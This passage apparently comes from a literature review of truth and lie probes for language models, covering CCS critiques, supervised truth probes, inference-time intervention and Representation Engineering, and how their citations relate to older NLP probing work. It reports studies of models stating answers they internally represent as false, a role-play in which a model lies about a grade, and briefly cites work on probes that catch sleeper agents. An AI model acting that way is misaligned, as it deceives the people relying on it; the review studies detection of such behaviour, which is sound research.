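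banana group: ± truth + ½(Δ₁ − Δ₂)

shed group: ± truth − ½(Δ₁ − Δ₂)

If the second term is larger than the first, the data splits most prominently by planted word. Laurito and colleagues also showed that directions along which these differences have a large variance tend to score well on both parts of the CCS loss, which helps explain why CCS and the principal-component method often agree.

Their remedy has three steps. They average the two vectors in each pair, which hides which answer is right but keeps the planted word. They group the averages with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself. Then they normalise each group separately, so that the gap Δ₁ disappears from one and Δ₂ from the other. The results on movie reviews with Mistral-7B, a small open model, as a share of correct answers:

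| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Top principal component | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Top principal component with cluster normalisation | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The method clearly helped with planted words, although it still performed worse than the supervised probe. It made little or no difference to sensitivity to prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues stated that it cannot distinguish the model's own knowledge from that of a character the model simulates.

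They also reproduced only part of the earlier criticism. They could not replicate the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice on three models, where both kinds of normalisation gave high accuracy. Alice's explicit opinion distracted probes on several models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes did little better than guessing on the reviews, but only a few tracked her opinion, so many had apparently found neither feature. Because the two studies used different models, these results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, but they suggest that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the model.

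Laurito and colleagues published at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, but they too cite only Alain and Bengio from the probing literature described earlier. Their method resembles amnesic probing, but it erases other prominent features rather than the property under study, to help the probe find that property.

### Whether the critics reinvented control tasks

The banana experiment resembles a control task in that both use randomly assigned labels. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes to predict the random labels, whereas Farquhar and colleagues trained theirs without labels for the planted words and tested which of two features it learned to detect.

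Measuring selectivity would not have caught this failure. The CCS probe is linear, the kind that did best in Hewitt and Liang's tests, and it did not need to memorise anything to find a word that was in the text. A probe can have high selectivity and still find the wrong feature when no labels specify the right one. The critics were therefore addressing a different concern, about which property a probe has found. This problem barely arises in supervised part-of-speech tagging, where the labels specify the property, though even there a probe can rely on something that only correlates with it.

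The theorems are closer to the older concern because they show that an unrestricted probe can fit any labels. A control task could test how far this applies to linear probes. A researcher would assign random answers to the questions, train a linear probe to reproduce them consistently and confidently, and compare its CCS loss on new questions with the loss of a probe for the real answers. If only the real answers gave a low loss, the theorems would matter much less in practice. Farquhar and colleagues left this question open and turned next to the planted features.

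Of the checks, the random probe has the clearest counterpart in the NLP literature, because it serves as a lower bound of the kind Belinkov recommended. Farquhar and colleagues took it from Roger's post and included it in their experiments.

By 2024 at least one of the NLP researchers had joined the work on CCS directly. Yanai Elazar, who had led the work on amnesic probing, co-wrote a paper on a successor called VINC-S, as did Walter Laurito. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published VINC-S partly because CCS's results varied so much between runs, data sets and models.

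## Three supervised truth probes of 2023

In the experiments on contrast-consistent search (CCS), an ordinary classifier trained on the correct labels usually did better than CCS. Three papers from 2023 used labels to train their truth probes. NLP researchers had studied this kind of probe since 2016, so their older warnings apply more directly to these probes than to CCS. The papers differ in the form of their probes and in whether the researchers also changed the model's activations to see how its answers changed.

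### A multilayer probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, began by suggesting why a language model might represent truth. A model has to predict how a text continues, and a text that says the sun orbits the Earth may well go on to call this an old misconception, whereas a true statement is usually followed by more facts. Keeping track of truth would therefore help with prediction. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, later showed that a one-layer toy model can learn to represent truth in this way. They trained it on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then slowly learned to separate true from false along a linear boundary, which improved its predictions. Shauli Ravfogel,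 the first author, had earlier worked on amnesic probing.

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of them, they filled in sentences from tables, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by taking a value from another row. For the sixth, scientific facts, ChatGPT wrote the statements and their opposites, and two people checked them. They then ran each statement through a language model and took its 4,096 activations at the final word from one of five layers. Their probe was a multilayer perceptron with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what true statements on the test topic look like.

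The table gives accuracy in percent for the best layer of each model. About half of the statements are true, so guessing gives about 50%.

| Method | Cities | Inventions | Elements | Animals | Companies | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 2 7B, layer 16 | 92.2 | 89.4 | 69.4 | 77.7 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Probe on OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | 81.3 | 72.7 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 81.2 | 68.2 | 71.0 |
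| Same kind of probe on BERT | 53.6 | 55.4 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 55.3 | 53.0 | 54.3 |
| Asking OPT-6.7B, with five examples | 54.2 | 48.0 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 51.5 | 53.7 |

The BERT row is a useful lower bound of the kind Belinkov's review recommended. The same probe does little better than guessing on the activations of this older, smaller model, so the probe alone can't account for the 83%. The probe also seems to measure more than how probable a sentence is. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability almost 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the probe gave the first a truth score of 0.03 and the second 0.62. But Azaria and Mitchell offered only a handful of such examples.

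The probe was less accurate on 245 statements that OPT had generated itself, the kind that matters for catching a model's errors. Accuracy at layer 20 fell to 60.3%, and the best layer reached 63.6%. The probe called about 70% of these statements true when fewer than half were. Using 30% of the statements to choose a stricter threshold raised the best accuracy on the rest to 71.3%. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probe accepts anything that sounds plausible. If so, it falls well short of detecting when the model is lying. None of their experiments changed the model's activations, so they could not tell whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

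### Shuffled labels

Azaria and Mitchell ran one check that closely resembles a control task. They shuffled the true and false labels and retrained the probe. Its training accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 86.4% with the real labels. They concluded that the probe lacks the capacity to fit the training data completely and must therefore be using real patterns.

The gap of 23.9 points resembles selectivity, but Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity on held-out text. They could detect memorisation there because they assigned random tags to words, which recur in new text. A shuffled label belongs to a single statement, so memorising it can raise only training accuracy.

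The conclusion about capacity is also doubtful. Unless the points are specially arranged, a linear classifier can separate almost any random labelling of them when there are fewer than about twice as many points as dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions that limit is about 8,000, and Azaria and Mitchell trained on roughly 5,000 statements. Their network can do anything a linear classifier can, and it has about 1.1 million weights. It probably failed to memorise the shuffled labels because they trained it for only five passes over the data. The test does show that the real labels are easier to learn than random ones, but the held-out topics are the better protection against memorisation.

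### Shifting attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used probes to decide where to intervene in a model to make its answers more truthful. They worked with attention heads, the components in each layer that gather information from earlier words. Each head produces a short vector, which the model adds to a running total called the residual stream.

Li and colleagues took their data from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit common misconceptions. They paired each question with its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 examples. For every head in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, they trained a linear probe on the head's output at the last token of the answer. The best probe, on the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs, while many others did no better than chance. Li and colleagues used 50% as the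 baseline, but TruthfulQA has more false answers than true ones, and always choosing "false" would score about 56%. They also split the pairs at random, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and the held-out data, and a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising the question or a similar answer.

*Inference-Time Intervention* compared probe accuracy with how often the model wrote true answers, and reported a gap of about 40 points between what the model "knows" and what it writes. This figure overstates the difference, because the probe only has to choose between two labels, whereas the model has to compose an answer.

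The intervention has three steps:

1. Rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the best K. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
2. For each of these heads, find a direction θ associated with truth, and the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it.
3. While the model writes its answer, add ασθ to the head's output at every token, where α sets the strength.

"Inference-Time Intervention" tested several directions θ, including a random one as a control, and tuned the intervention strength α separately for each. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". All figures are percentages for LLaMA-7B.

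| Direction added | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 |
| Random | 31.2 | 32.3 | 25.8 |
| CCS | 33.4 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8 | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| Mean of true minus mean of false | 42.3 | 45.1 | 28.8 |

The random direction is a control, like the random deletions in amnesic probing. It changed the main score by less than a point, so disturbing the model isn't enough to produce the effect. The probe's weights raised the score by 4.3 points, compared with 11.8 for the difference between the means. A direction that classifies answers well may therefore be a poor guide to what changes the model's behaviour.

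The method worked even better on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, raising the main score from 32.5% to 65.1%. It also brought small gains on three other question sets without further tuning. But on LLaMA-7B, putting example answers in the prompt scored higher than the intervention (49.5% against 43.5%) when both methods used 5% of the questions.

It is less clear that the shifted direction represents truth. The gain on multiple-choice questions was only about three points, and strong shifts made the model decline to answer more often. When asked what Salieri did to Mozart, the original model answered that he killed him. With the intervention, the answer was that Salieri "was not a contemporary of Mozart", which is false but was scored as true. A direction that made the model deny things more often would also raise its score on TruthfulQA, a test full of misconceptions.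 Li and colleagues wrote that TruthfulQA covers only one aspect of truth, and they did not claim to understand what the intervention does inside the model.

### Truth directions and negation

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann, who had also criticised CCS, found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark (2023) took up this problem in *The Geometry of Truth*. They built data sets of simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and added negated versions of the statements about cities and Spanish words.

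To choose where to place the probe, they gave LLaMA-13B prompts that ended with a statement for it to label TRUE or FALSE. They ran two versions of a prompt, one ending with a true statement and the other with a false one, and copied activations one at a time from one run into the other. The activations that most changed the answer when copied included a group at the end of the statement, in layers 7 to 13, so they probed the residual stream at layer 13, over the final period. Azaria and Mitchell had compared layers by the accuracy of their probes, which doesn't show whether the model uses the activations there.

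Marks and Tegmark used logistic regression and CCS, and introduced a simpler probe that needs no training. If μ⁺ is the average activation for true statements and μ⁻ the average for false ones, then

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θ·x)

where σ is now the function that turns a number into a probability. They called this mass-mean probing, after the same choice of direction in Li and colleagues' work. Logistic regression looks for the boundary that best separates the two groups, so it tilts its direction to avoid interference from other features that overlap with truth. The tilt helps with classification, but the resulting direction may not be the one along which the model represents truth. This would also explain why Li and colleagues had less success when they added the probe's own weights.

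A direction learned from one data set often worked on others. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish statements with at least 92% accuracy. But the direction for statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction for their negations. Marks and Tegmark proposed that the activations contain both truth and some other feature, such as a close association between a city and a country, which goes with truth in plain statements and against it in negated ones. Suppose truth lies along (1, 1) and the other feature along (−1, 1). Then the true and false statements differ along

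plain statements: (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2)

negated statements: (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0)

These two directions are at right angles, although the truth direction is the same in both cases. If this is correct, training on plain and negated statements together should cancel the other feature. Training on both did improve transfer to new data sets.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes merely detect likely text. They trained other probes on passages that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely one. These probes mostly did badly at telling true statements from false ones, so the truth probes must use something more than likelihood. This test controls for one specific alternative explanation, and it suits whole statements better than randomly assigned labels would. Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that they could not separate truth from closely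 related properties such as being widely believed.

### Changing how a model labels statements

Marks and Tegmark then added their truth directions to the group of activations they had found, while LLaMA labeled statements about Spanish words. They trained the directions on other data sets. They measured the model's lean towards TRUE as the probability difference PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), and the effect on false statements as

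effect = (PD for false statements after the shift − PD for false statements) / (PD for true statements − PD for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it normally labels true ones. For true statements, they subtracted the direction and measured the opposite change in the same way.

| Direction learned from | Method | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | Llama 2 13B, false to true | Llama 2 13B, true to false |
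|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
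| Likely text | Mass-mean | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The most effective direction for turning true into false moved LLaMA-13B from answering TRUE with an average probability of 77% to answering FALSE with 92%. The researchers had learned this direction from statements about cities and applied it to statements about Spanish, which is strong evidence that it can affect the model's judgment. Adding the negated statements strengthened the effect in every comparison, as their explanation predicts.

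Marks and Tegmark described the likely-text effects as much smaller than those of the truth directions. This is true for logistic regression, but with the mass-mean method on Llama 2, likely text had an effect of 0.68 in the false-to-true test, compared with 0.77 for cities. Much of the push towards TRUE might therefore come from something other than truth. A comparison with a random direction, which Li and colleagues had included, would have helped to show how much.

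### The three reference lists

None of these papers cites control tasks, information-theoretic probing or amnesic probing in the versions compared here. The table also shows where the researchers used a similar method without citing the earlier work.

| Part of the literature | Azaria and Mitchell, published version | Li and colleagues | Marks and Tegmark, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic classifiers | Not cited, though the method is the same | Named and applied | Named and applied |
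| Control tasks | Not cited; similar test with shuffled labels | Not cited | Not cited; comparison with likely text |
| Information-theoretic probing | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Amnesic probing | Not cited | Not cited; adds directions to activations | Not cited; adds and subtracts directions |
| Belinkov's review | Not cited | Named | Not cited |

Azaria and Mitchell posted their preprint in April 2023 and revised it in October. They must have added the Llama 2 experiments between those versions, because Meta released the model in July. The final version appeared in December in the proceedings of EMNLP, where Hewitt and Liang had presented control tasks four years earlier, but it still cites none of the probing work. Its related-work section covers false statements in machine translation and summarisation, ways to reduce them, and data sets for checking facts. The only earlier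 method it mentions for finding truth in activations is CCS. It cites a translation paper that Elena Voita co-wrote, but not her paper on probing. Azaria and Mitchell seem to have regarded their work as a tool for detecting false output, and to have looked for predecessors in that area.

The omission matters most for Azaria and Mitchell because their probe is a multilayer perceptron, and Hewitt and Liang had shown that such probes can reach high accuracy by memorising. Azaria and Mitchell evidently saw the risk, since they shuffled the labels, but they didn't point readers to a more developed version of the test.

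Li and colleagues introduce the probe as a standard tool and cite three works for it: Alain and Bengio, a 2019 paper by Ian Tenney and colleagues on where BERT represents grammar, and Belinkov's review. They date the review to 2016, six years before its publication in a journal. They cite it only here and do not discuss it.

Li and colleagues used two techniques that had closer precedents in NLP than the ones they cite. After training a probe, they trained another at right angles to it and found that it still did better than chance, so truth was readable along more than one direction. They credit the idea to Fabien Roger's forum post on CCS, but don't cite the work on nullspace projection that he pointed readers to there. The second technique was to add the probe's own weights to the model's activations, which amounts to moving them one gradient step towards "truthful". Li and colleagues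 trace the idea of changing activations to methods for controlling generated text, the earliest from 2019. But Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had used a probe's gradients in 2018 to correct a language model's grammar, and Li and colleagues don't cite that work, though Belinkov's review covers it.

In October 2023, Marks and Tegmark cited Alain and Bengio for linear probes, and a survey of NLP research on individual neurons. They compared their paper mainly with other truth probes. They noted that Burns and colleagues and Azaria and Mitchell had run no causal experiments, and presented their own interventions as more localised than those of Li and colleagues. Amnesic probing also tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds, but Marks and Tegmark approached this question through more recent work on editing facts in language models, which they cited for the technique of copying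 activations between runs.

A later version of the paper, which covers Llama 2 models of three sizes, adds an appendix on concept erasure, the removal of a property from activations. The appendix cites a 2023 theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues. The theorem shows that if true and false statements have the same average activation, no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses. Removing the single direction μ⁺ − μ⁻, which is Marks and Tegmark's truth direction, makes the averages equal. A researcher could therefore erase linearly readable truth from a data set by deleting that direction, without the repeated rounds of nullspace projection. This brings the paper close to the research behind amnesic probing, although the appendix uses the theorem to explain the mass-mean direction and not to test the model.

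### Inherited criticisms

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, recent linear probes inherit criticisms from the older literature, including "a lack of causal grounding". Their two supervised examples, Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark, both include interventions on the model. Saphra and Wiegreffe don't cite Azaria and Mitchell, whose probe fits this criticism better because it shows that truth can be predicted from activations but leaves open whether the model uses that information.

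The two linear papers answer part of the causal criticism. Both show that moving activations along a direction changes what the model writes, and Li and colleagues show that a random direction barely does. Amnesic probing instead tests whether the model relies on the information in its ordinary work. Adding a large amount of a direction could change a model's answers even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. To test for reliance, researchers would have to delete the direction and see whether this reduced the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones more than deleting a random direction did.

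Marks and Tegmark carried out half of such a test in October 2023. They removed the few directions along which the model's activations varied most, and found that a new linear probe could recover almost nothing about truth from what remained. They did not report how the model labeled statements after the removal. Without that result, the causal evidence in both papers is limited to the effects of adding or subtracting a truth direction.

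The concern about memorisation applies differently to each paper, and knowing whether a probe is linear isn't enough to resolve it. Each of Li and colleagues' probes had 128 weights and thousands of training examples, far too many examples for it to memorise random labels. Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression had 5,120 weights and about 1,200 training statements on cities, so it could have fitted almost any labels perfectly. Their evidence against memorisation comes from transfer to other data sets and from the mass-mean probe, which only subtracts one average from another. Azaria and Mitchell's evidence also comes from transfer.

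## Representation engineering: probing references added between versions

In October 2023, the month in which Marks and Tegmark posted their first version, Zou, Phan and colleagues extended the search from truth to many other concepts in *Representation Engineering*. They looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, morality, power and emotion. They called finding such a direction "representation reading" and using one to change the model's behaviour "representation control".

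"Representation Engineering" takes its framework from cognitive neuroscience, where one school explains thought by patterns of activity across many neurons and another by connections between individual neurons. Its vocabulary of scans, stimuli and neural activity comes from brain imaging. But the last step of its reading method fits a linear model to activations, as a linear probe does.

### Linear artificial tomography

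The basic reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), has three steps.

1. Design a stimulus and a task. For a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher puts each text into a template that asks about the concept and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". For a behaviour such as honesty, the researcher uses the same text twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
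2. Collect the activations. For a concept, these usually come from the last token of the template. For a behaviour, they come from every token of the model's reply.
3. Fit a linear model. Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.

They did not apply PCA to the activations themselves. They grouped the texts into pairs, often at random, and took the difference between the two activation vectors in each pair:

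d = normalise(h₁ − h₂)

v = the unit vector along which the differences d vary most

score of a new text = h · v

The vector v is called the reading vector. If the texts differ mainly in truthfulness, most of the differences should point along a truth direction, forwards or backwards depending on which text came first. For honesty, the honest version always comes first, so the researchers reversed the sign of every second difference. The reversal matters because PCA subtracts the average before finding the direction of greatest variation. If every difference were close to (2, 0), subtracting the average would leave only noise. With every second sign reversed, the differences would be close to (2, 0) or (−2, 0), so they would average to about zero and vary most along the first coordinate.

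LAT closely resembles the principal-component method that Burns and colleagues tested alongside contrast-consistent search (CCS). Each of their pairs contained the same question with opposite answers, while LAT can pair unrelated texts because its template directs the model to the concept. When Zou and colleagues left the template out of a test on pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, accuracy fell sharply.

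LAT needs a few labels, although "Representation Engineering" describes it as unsupervised because PCA needs none. PCA finds a direction v, but it cannot determine whether v or −v points towards truth, or which layer to use. One of the paper's main tests used 25 labeled examples from a set of science exam questions to choose both the sign and the layer.

### Reading truthfulness and honesty

Zou and colleagues compared LAT with two ways of getting an answer from the model's output on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Li and colleagues had also used. Standard scoring picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The other method prompts the model to rate each answer's truthfulness from "very low" to "very high". The table gives accuracy in percent for three sizes of Llama 2 chat model, with the range for LAT across three sets of texts.

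| Model | Standard scoring | Rating by the model | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often give answers they internally represent as false, and called this dishonesty. The largest model's results support that reading only weakly. Asking the model for a rating, without any access to its activations, closed 29 of the 40 points between standard scoring and the best LAT result, so much of the gap comes from how standard scoring poses the question. The comparison also omits the ordinary method, a linear probe trained on labels.

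An appendix compares LAT with CCS on six data sets using the DeBERTa model, and LAT averaged 82% to CCS's 69%. The CCS figures come from Burns and colleagues' paper. LAT used new prompts and read the activations at a different word, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the linear model. The closest comparison would have been with Burns and colleagues' principal-component method, which the appendix leaves out.

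In another appendix, Zou and colleagues ran a test on LAT much like Farquhar and colleagues' test of CCS with Alice's opinion. The prompt included a user's guess, chosen at random, about how truthful an answer was. On TruthfulQA, the 7B model's accuracy with LAT fell from 53.9% to 37.9% when the researchers read the last token, their default. This was a relative loss of 30%, compared with 15% when the model gave ratings. When they read the pieces of the word "truthfulness" in the template, the loss was between 1% and 6%. Zou and colleagues presented the experiment as evidence that LAT resists misleading prompts, but for this model and data set it did so only at some tokens.

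To find a reading vector for honesty, "Representation Engineering" used true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data. Each prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, then gave one of the statements. A vector trained to separate the two conditions did so with more than 90% accuracy on new examples. The statement was true in both conditions, so this result shows that the activations carry information about the instruction, but not that the vector detects lies.

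Zou and colleagues then applied the vector to replies in which the model had a reason to lie, such as when it played a student who had thrown out the teacher's gradebook and had to report a bad grade. The score rose when the model claimed a better grade, but also when it only talked about lying. They reported a similar problem with a detector for immorality, which responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text, and acknowledged that the detector may not track intent. They raised the familiar concern that a probe may find something correlated with the intended property, but did not refer to the NLP work.

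### Five linear models compared

The paper's most useful experiment for readers who know the probing literature is in section 5.1. It concerns utility, meaning how pleasant a situation is for the person in it, and uses pairs of scenarios in which people had judged one better than the other. Zou and colleagues ran LAT on the 13B chat model and changed only the linear model in the third step.

"Representation Engineering" tested each direction in three ways. The reading test used the direction to classify new scenarios. The control test cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment classifier then measured whether the continuation with the direction added was more positive. The third test, called termination, removed the direction from the activations and measured the drop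 in accuracy.

| Linear model | How it finds the direction | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Weights of a trained classifier | Yes | Highest reading accuracy, little or no control |
| Mean difference | Average for better scenarios minus average for worse ones | Yes | Best across the three tests |
| PCA | Direction of greatest variation | No | Clear effects in all three |
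| K-means | Difference between the centres of two clusters | No | Clear effects in all three |
| Prompt difference | Activation for "Love" minus activation for "Hate" | No | Good reading and control, but removal barely lowered accuracy |

Logistic regression is an ordinary linear probe, so the experiment compares LAT directly with the older method. The probe was the most accurate method for reading but failed at control. That failure agrees with Li and colleagues' weak results from adding a probe's own weights, and it supports the warning in the amnesic probing work that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what affects the model. Zou and colleagues likewise concluded that researchers should test more than correlation.

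The removal test uses the operation at the centre of amnesic probing:

h′ = h − (h · v / ‖v‖²) v

This subtracts the part of the activation vector h that lies along v. It is a single round of nullspace projection, so a property may remain encoded along other directions. That could explain why removing the "Love" minus "Hate" direction had so little effect. Section 5.1 also has no comparison with a random direction, so some of the damage in the removal test could come from changing the activations at all, rather than from removing v specifically.

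Zou and colleagues included such a comparison elsewhere. In an experiment on famous quotations, Llama 2 13B completed 89.3% of them word for word. Subtracting a direction for memorised text lowered this to 47.6%, while subtracting a shuffled version of the same vector lowered it only to 85.4%, which is good evidence that the particular direction matters. They evidently understood the purpose of a control but used one less consistently than Elazar and colleagues had.

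*Representation Engineering* also describes a fourth kind of test, recovery, in which researchers remove a concept's direction, put it back and check whether the model's performance returns. It compares removal to lesion studies in neuroscience and recovery to rescue experiments in genetics. Elazar and colleagues had run both kinds of test on parts of speech in 2020. The paper's later version cites them in its related-work section, but neither version cites them where it describes the tests.

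### What changed between versions

The related-work section of version 2, posted on 3 October 2023, does not mention linear probes, Belinkov's review, or amnesic probing. That version already included the comparison with logistic regression, so Zou and colleagues had used a diagnostic classifier without relating it to the literature on such classifiers.

A later version of "Representation Engineering" adds two sentences about probing. The first describes linear classifier probes as "a common tool in this area" and cites Alain and Bengio and Belinkov's review. The second cites Elazar and colleagues as showing that removing the directions found by linear probes can reduce performance on some tasks. Both sentences had been added by the March 2025 version.

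On the scale used here, the revised paper names Belinkov's review and briefly discusses diagnostic classifiers and amnesic probing. It still cites no paper on control tasks or information-theoretic probing. The sentence on probes is awkwardly placed in a paragraph about image models, where it is followed by the statement that "these earlier works focused primarily on vision models" before the discussion turns to language models. A reader could easily conclude that researchers developed probing for images and only recently applied it to language, although Belinkov's review is mainly about language.

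The new references did not lead to new tests in section 5.1. Its text and the appendix describing the five linear models are the same in both versions. One table of question-answering results did change: RACE, a reading-comprehension data set, replaced Winogrande, a test of common sense. Zou and colleagues also added a warning that some runs do much worse than the average because PCA picks up superficial features of the sampled texts. Both Belinkov's review and the critics of CCS would lead a reader to expect this limitation of the method, but they do not connect the warning to either.

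### Belinkov's post

In 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the review, commented on the paper in a Twitter post that Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint in their reference list. He welcomed "important work" on interpreting and controlling language models and tagged Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, the paper's first and last authors. But he regretted that the work "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics" from the previous five years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the missing work included direct precedents and better baselines.

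The available dates don't establish whether the post led to the new references. Saphra and Wiegreffe give only the year of the post, so it may have appeared after the revision. A link is plausible, though, because one of the new references is to Belinkov's own review.

Even if the post came first, it may not have prompted the change. Authors often add references to a preprint after private messages, reviews or further reading, and Zou and colleagues give no reason for adding these. The choice of works is also weak evidence that the post influenced them. Li and colleagues, whom the representation engineering paper cites, had already cited Belinkov's review and Alain and Bengio's paper as standard references for probes. Anyone looking for a reference on probing in 2023 might well have chosen the same two.

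The additions also address only part of the complaint. The revised reference list omits two earlier papers that combined reading a network's internals with changing its behaviour: Mario Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 study of grammar, and a 2019 paper by Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues on identifying and controlling individual neurons in translation models.

The revised paper cites some neighbouring research, including two papers that Belinkov co-wrote on editing facts in language models and several on concept erasure. One of the erasure papers was led by Shauli Ravfogel, who had devised nullspace projection. The revised paper neglects the literature on how to check a probe's score.

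### Greenblatt's objection and the authors' case

A separate objection from within the AI safety community concerned the results more than the references. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, had written enthusiastically about the paper in a post on honest AI. In a reply, *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that the post overstated how much the method adds to existing ones. Greenblatt thought the natural comparison was with a linear classifier trained on the same activations, which is "an extremely well known technique".

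Greenblatt pointed to section 5.1, where an ordinary probe reads the concept as well as LAT does, though he found the section's comparison unclear and thought one experiment was limited evidence. He expected ordinary probes to detect lies about as well as LAT, too. The paper shows no case where ordinary probes fail and LAT clearly succeeds.

LAT typically needed between 5 and 128 texts or pairs. Zou and colleagues first argued for it on the grounds that working without labels avoids the annotators' biases. As with CCS, avoiding labels would matter most for questions that people can't judge for themselves.

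Greenblatt accepted that LAT might need less data, but doubted that this matters much in practice. He also argued that the method needs a data set in which the chosen concept is the main thing that varies, and that building one is similar in practice to labeling. If something else varies more, PCA will find that instead. The CCS experiments with planted words support this point, as does the revised paper's warning about superficial features. Building the data set for the honesty experiment, for example, required the researchers to write the two opposing instructions themselves.

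Zou and colleagues also argued that LAT's directions can change a model as well as read it, and that a reading method deserves more trust if it also enables control, since control is causal evidence. Greenblatt credited them with combining the two and showing how each can check the other, but expected this to improve the classifier only moderately, if at all. He noted that a direction for "this text contains a lie" differs from one for "I am about to lie". Adding the first might make a model lie more, but only because it continues in the manner of the text before it. He wrote that if control is the aim, the method should be compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and he did not think the paper had done this.

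The results for control on TruthfulQA, given here as accuracy in percent, are less favourable to reading vectors than the paper's headline suggests.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation addition, an earlier method | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vectors | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Trained adapters | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Contrast vectors on the 13B model produced the headline gain of 18.1 points. This method runs every input under two prompts, one asking for a truthful answer and one for an untruthful one, and adds the difference between the resulting activations. The adapters are small trained additions to the model's weights that imitate the same shift. Their training formula has a term for the reading vector, but Zou and colleagues set that term's coefficient to zero in this experiment. The two most effective methods therefore did not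 use the reading vector, so their success can't show that it represents truth. The reading vector added 3.1 points on the smaller model and 6.5 on the larger.

LAT controls the model's behaviour better than logistic regression, which read utility accurately but barely changed what the model did. However, the difference between the means also works for control. It was the best method in section 5.1, and Li and colleagues had already used it to make a model more truthful. Greenblatt also suggested this simple alternative, but did not know whether anyone had used it for both reading and control. Marks and Tegmark had done so in October 2023 with their mass-mean probe.

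## Later knowledge and lie detectors, with and without NLP co-authors

Who wrote the paper may explain gaps like those in Zou and colleagues' reference list. A researcher who has published on probes knows the literature and can cite it in a draft within minutes. If this is the main reason, papers on detecting knowledge and lies should cite the earlier work more fully when they have NLP co-authors than when they don't.

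### Author lists

Several of the researchers have worked in both fields, so sorting the papers by employer would be misleading. The clearest NLP connection is in *LEACE* (Nora Belrose, David Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which describes a new way to remove a concept from a model's activations. The work came largely from EleutherAI, but two of the six authors had co-written earlier probing papers. Shauli Ravfogel had co-developed nullspace projection and amnesic probing, and Ryan Cotterell was a co-author of Pimentel and colleagues' paper on information-theoretic probing. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) has Belinkov as its last author.

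A less obvious case is *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a research note Anthropic published in April 2024. Its authors include Sam Bowman, an NLP researcher who co-wrote a 2018 probing study that compared trained and untrained networks.

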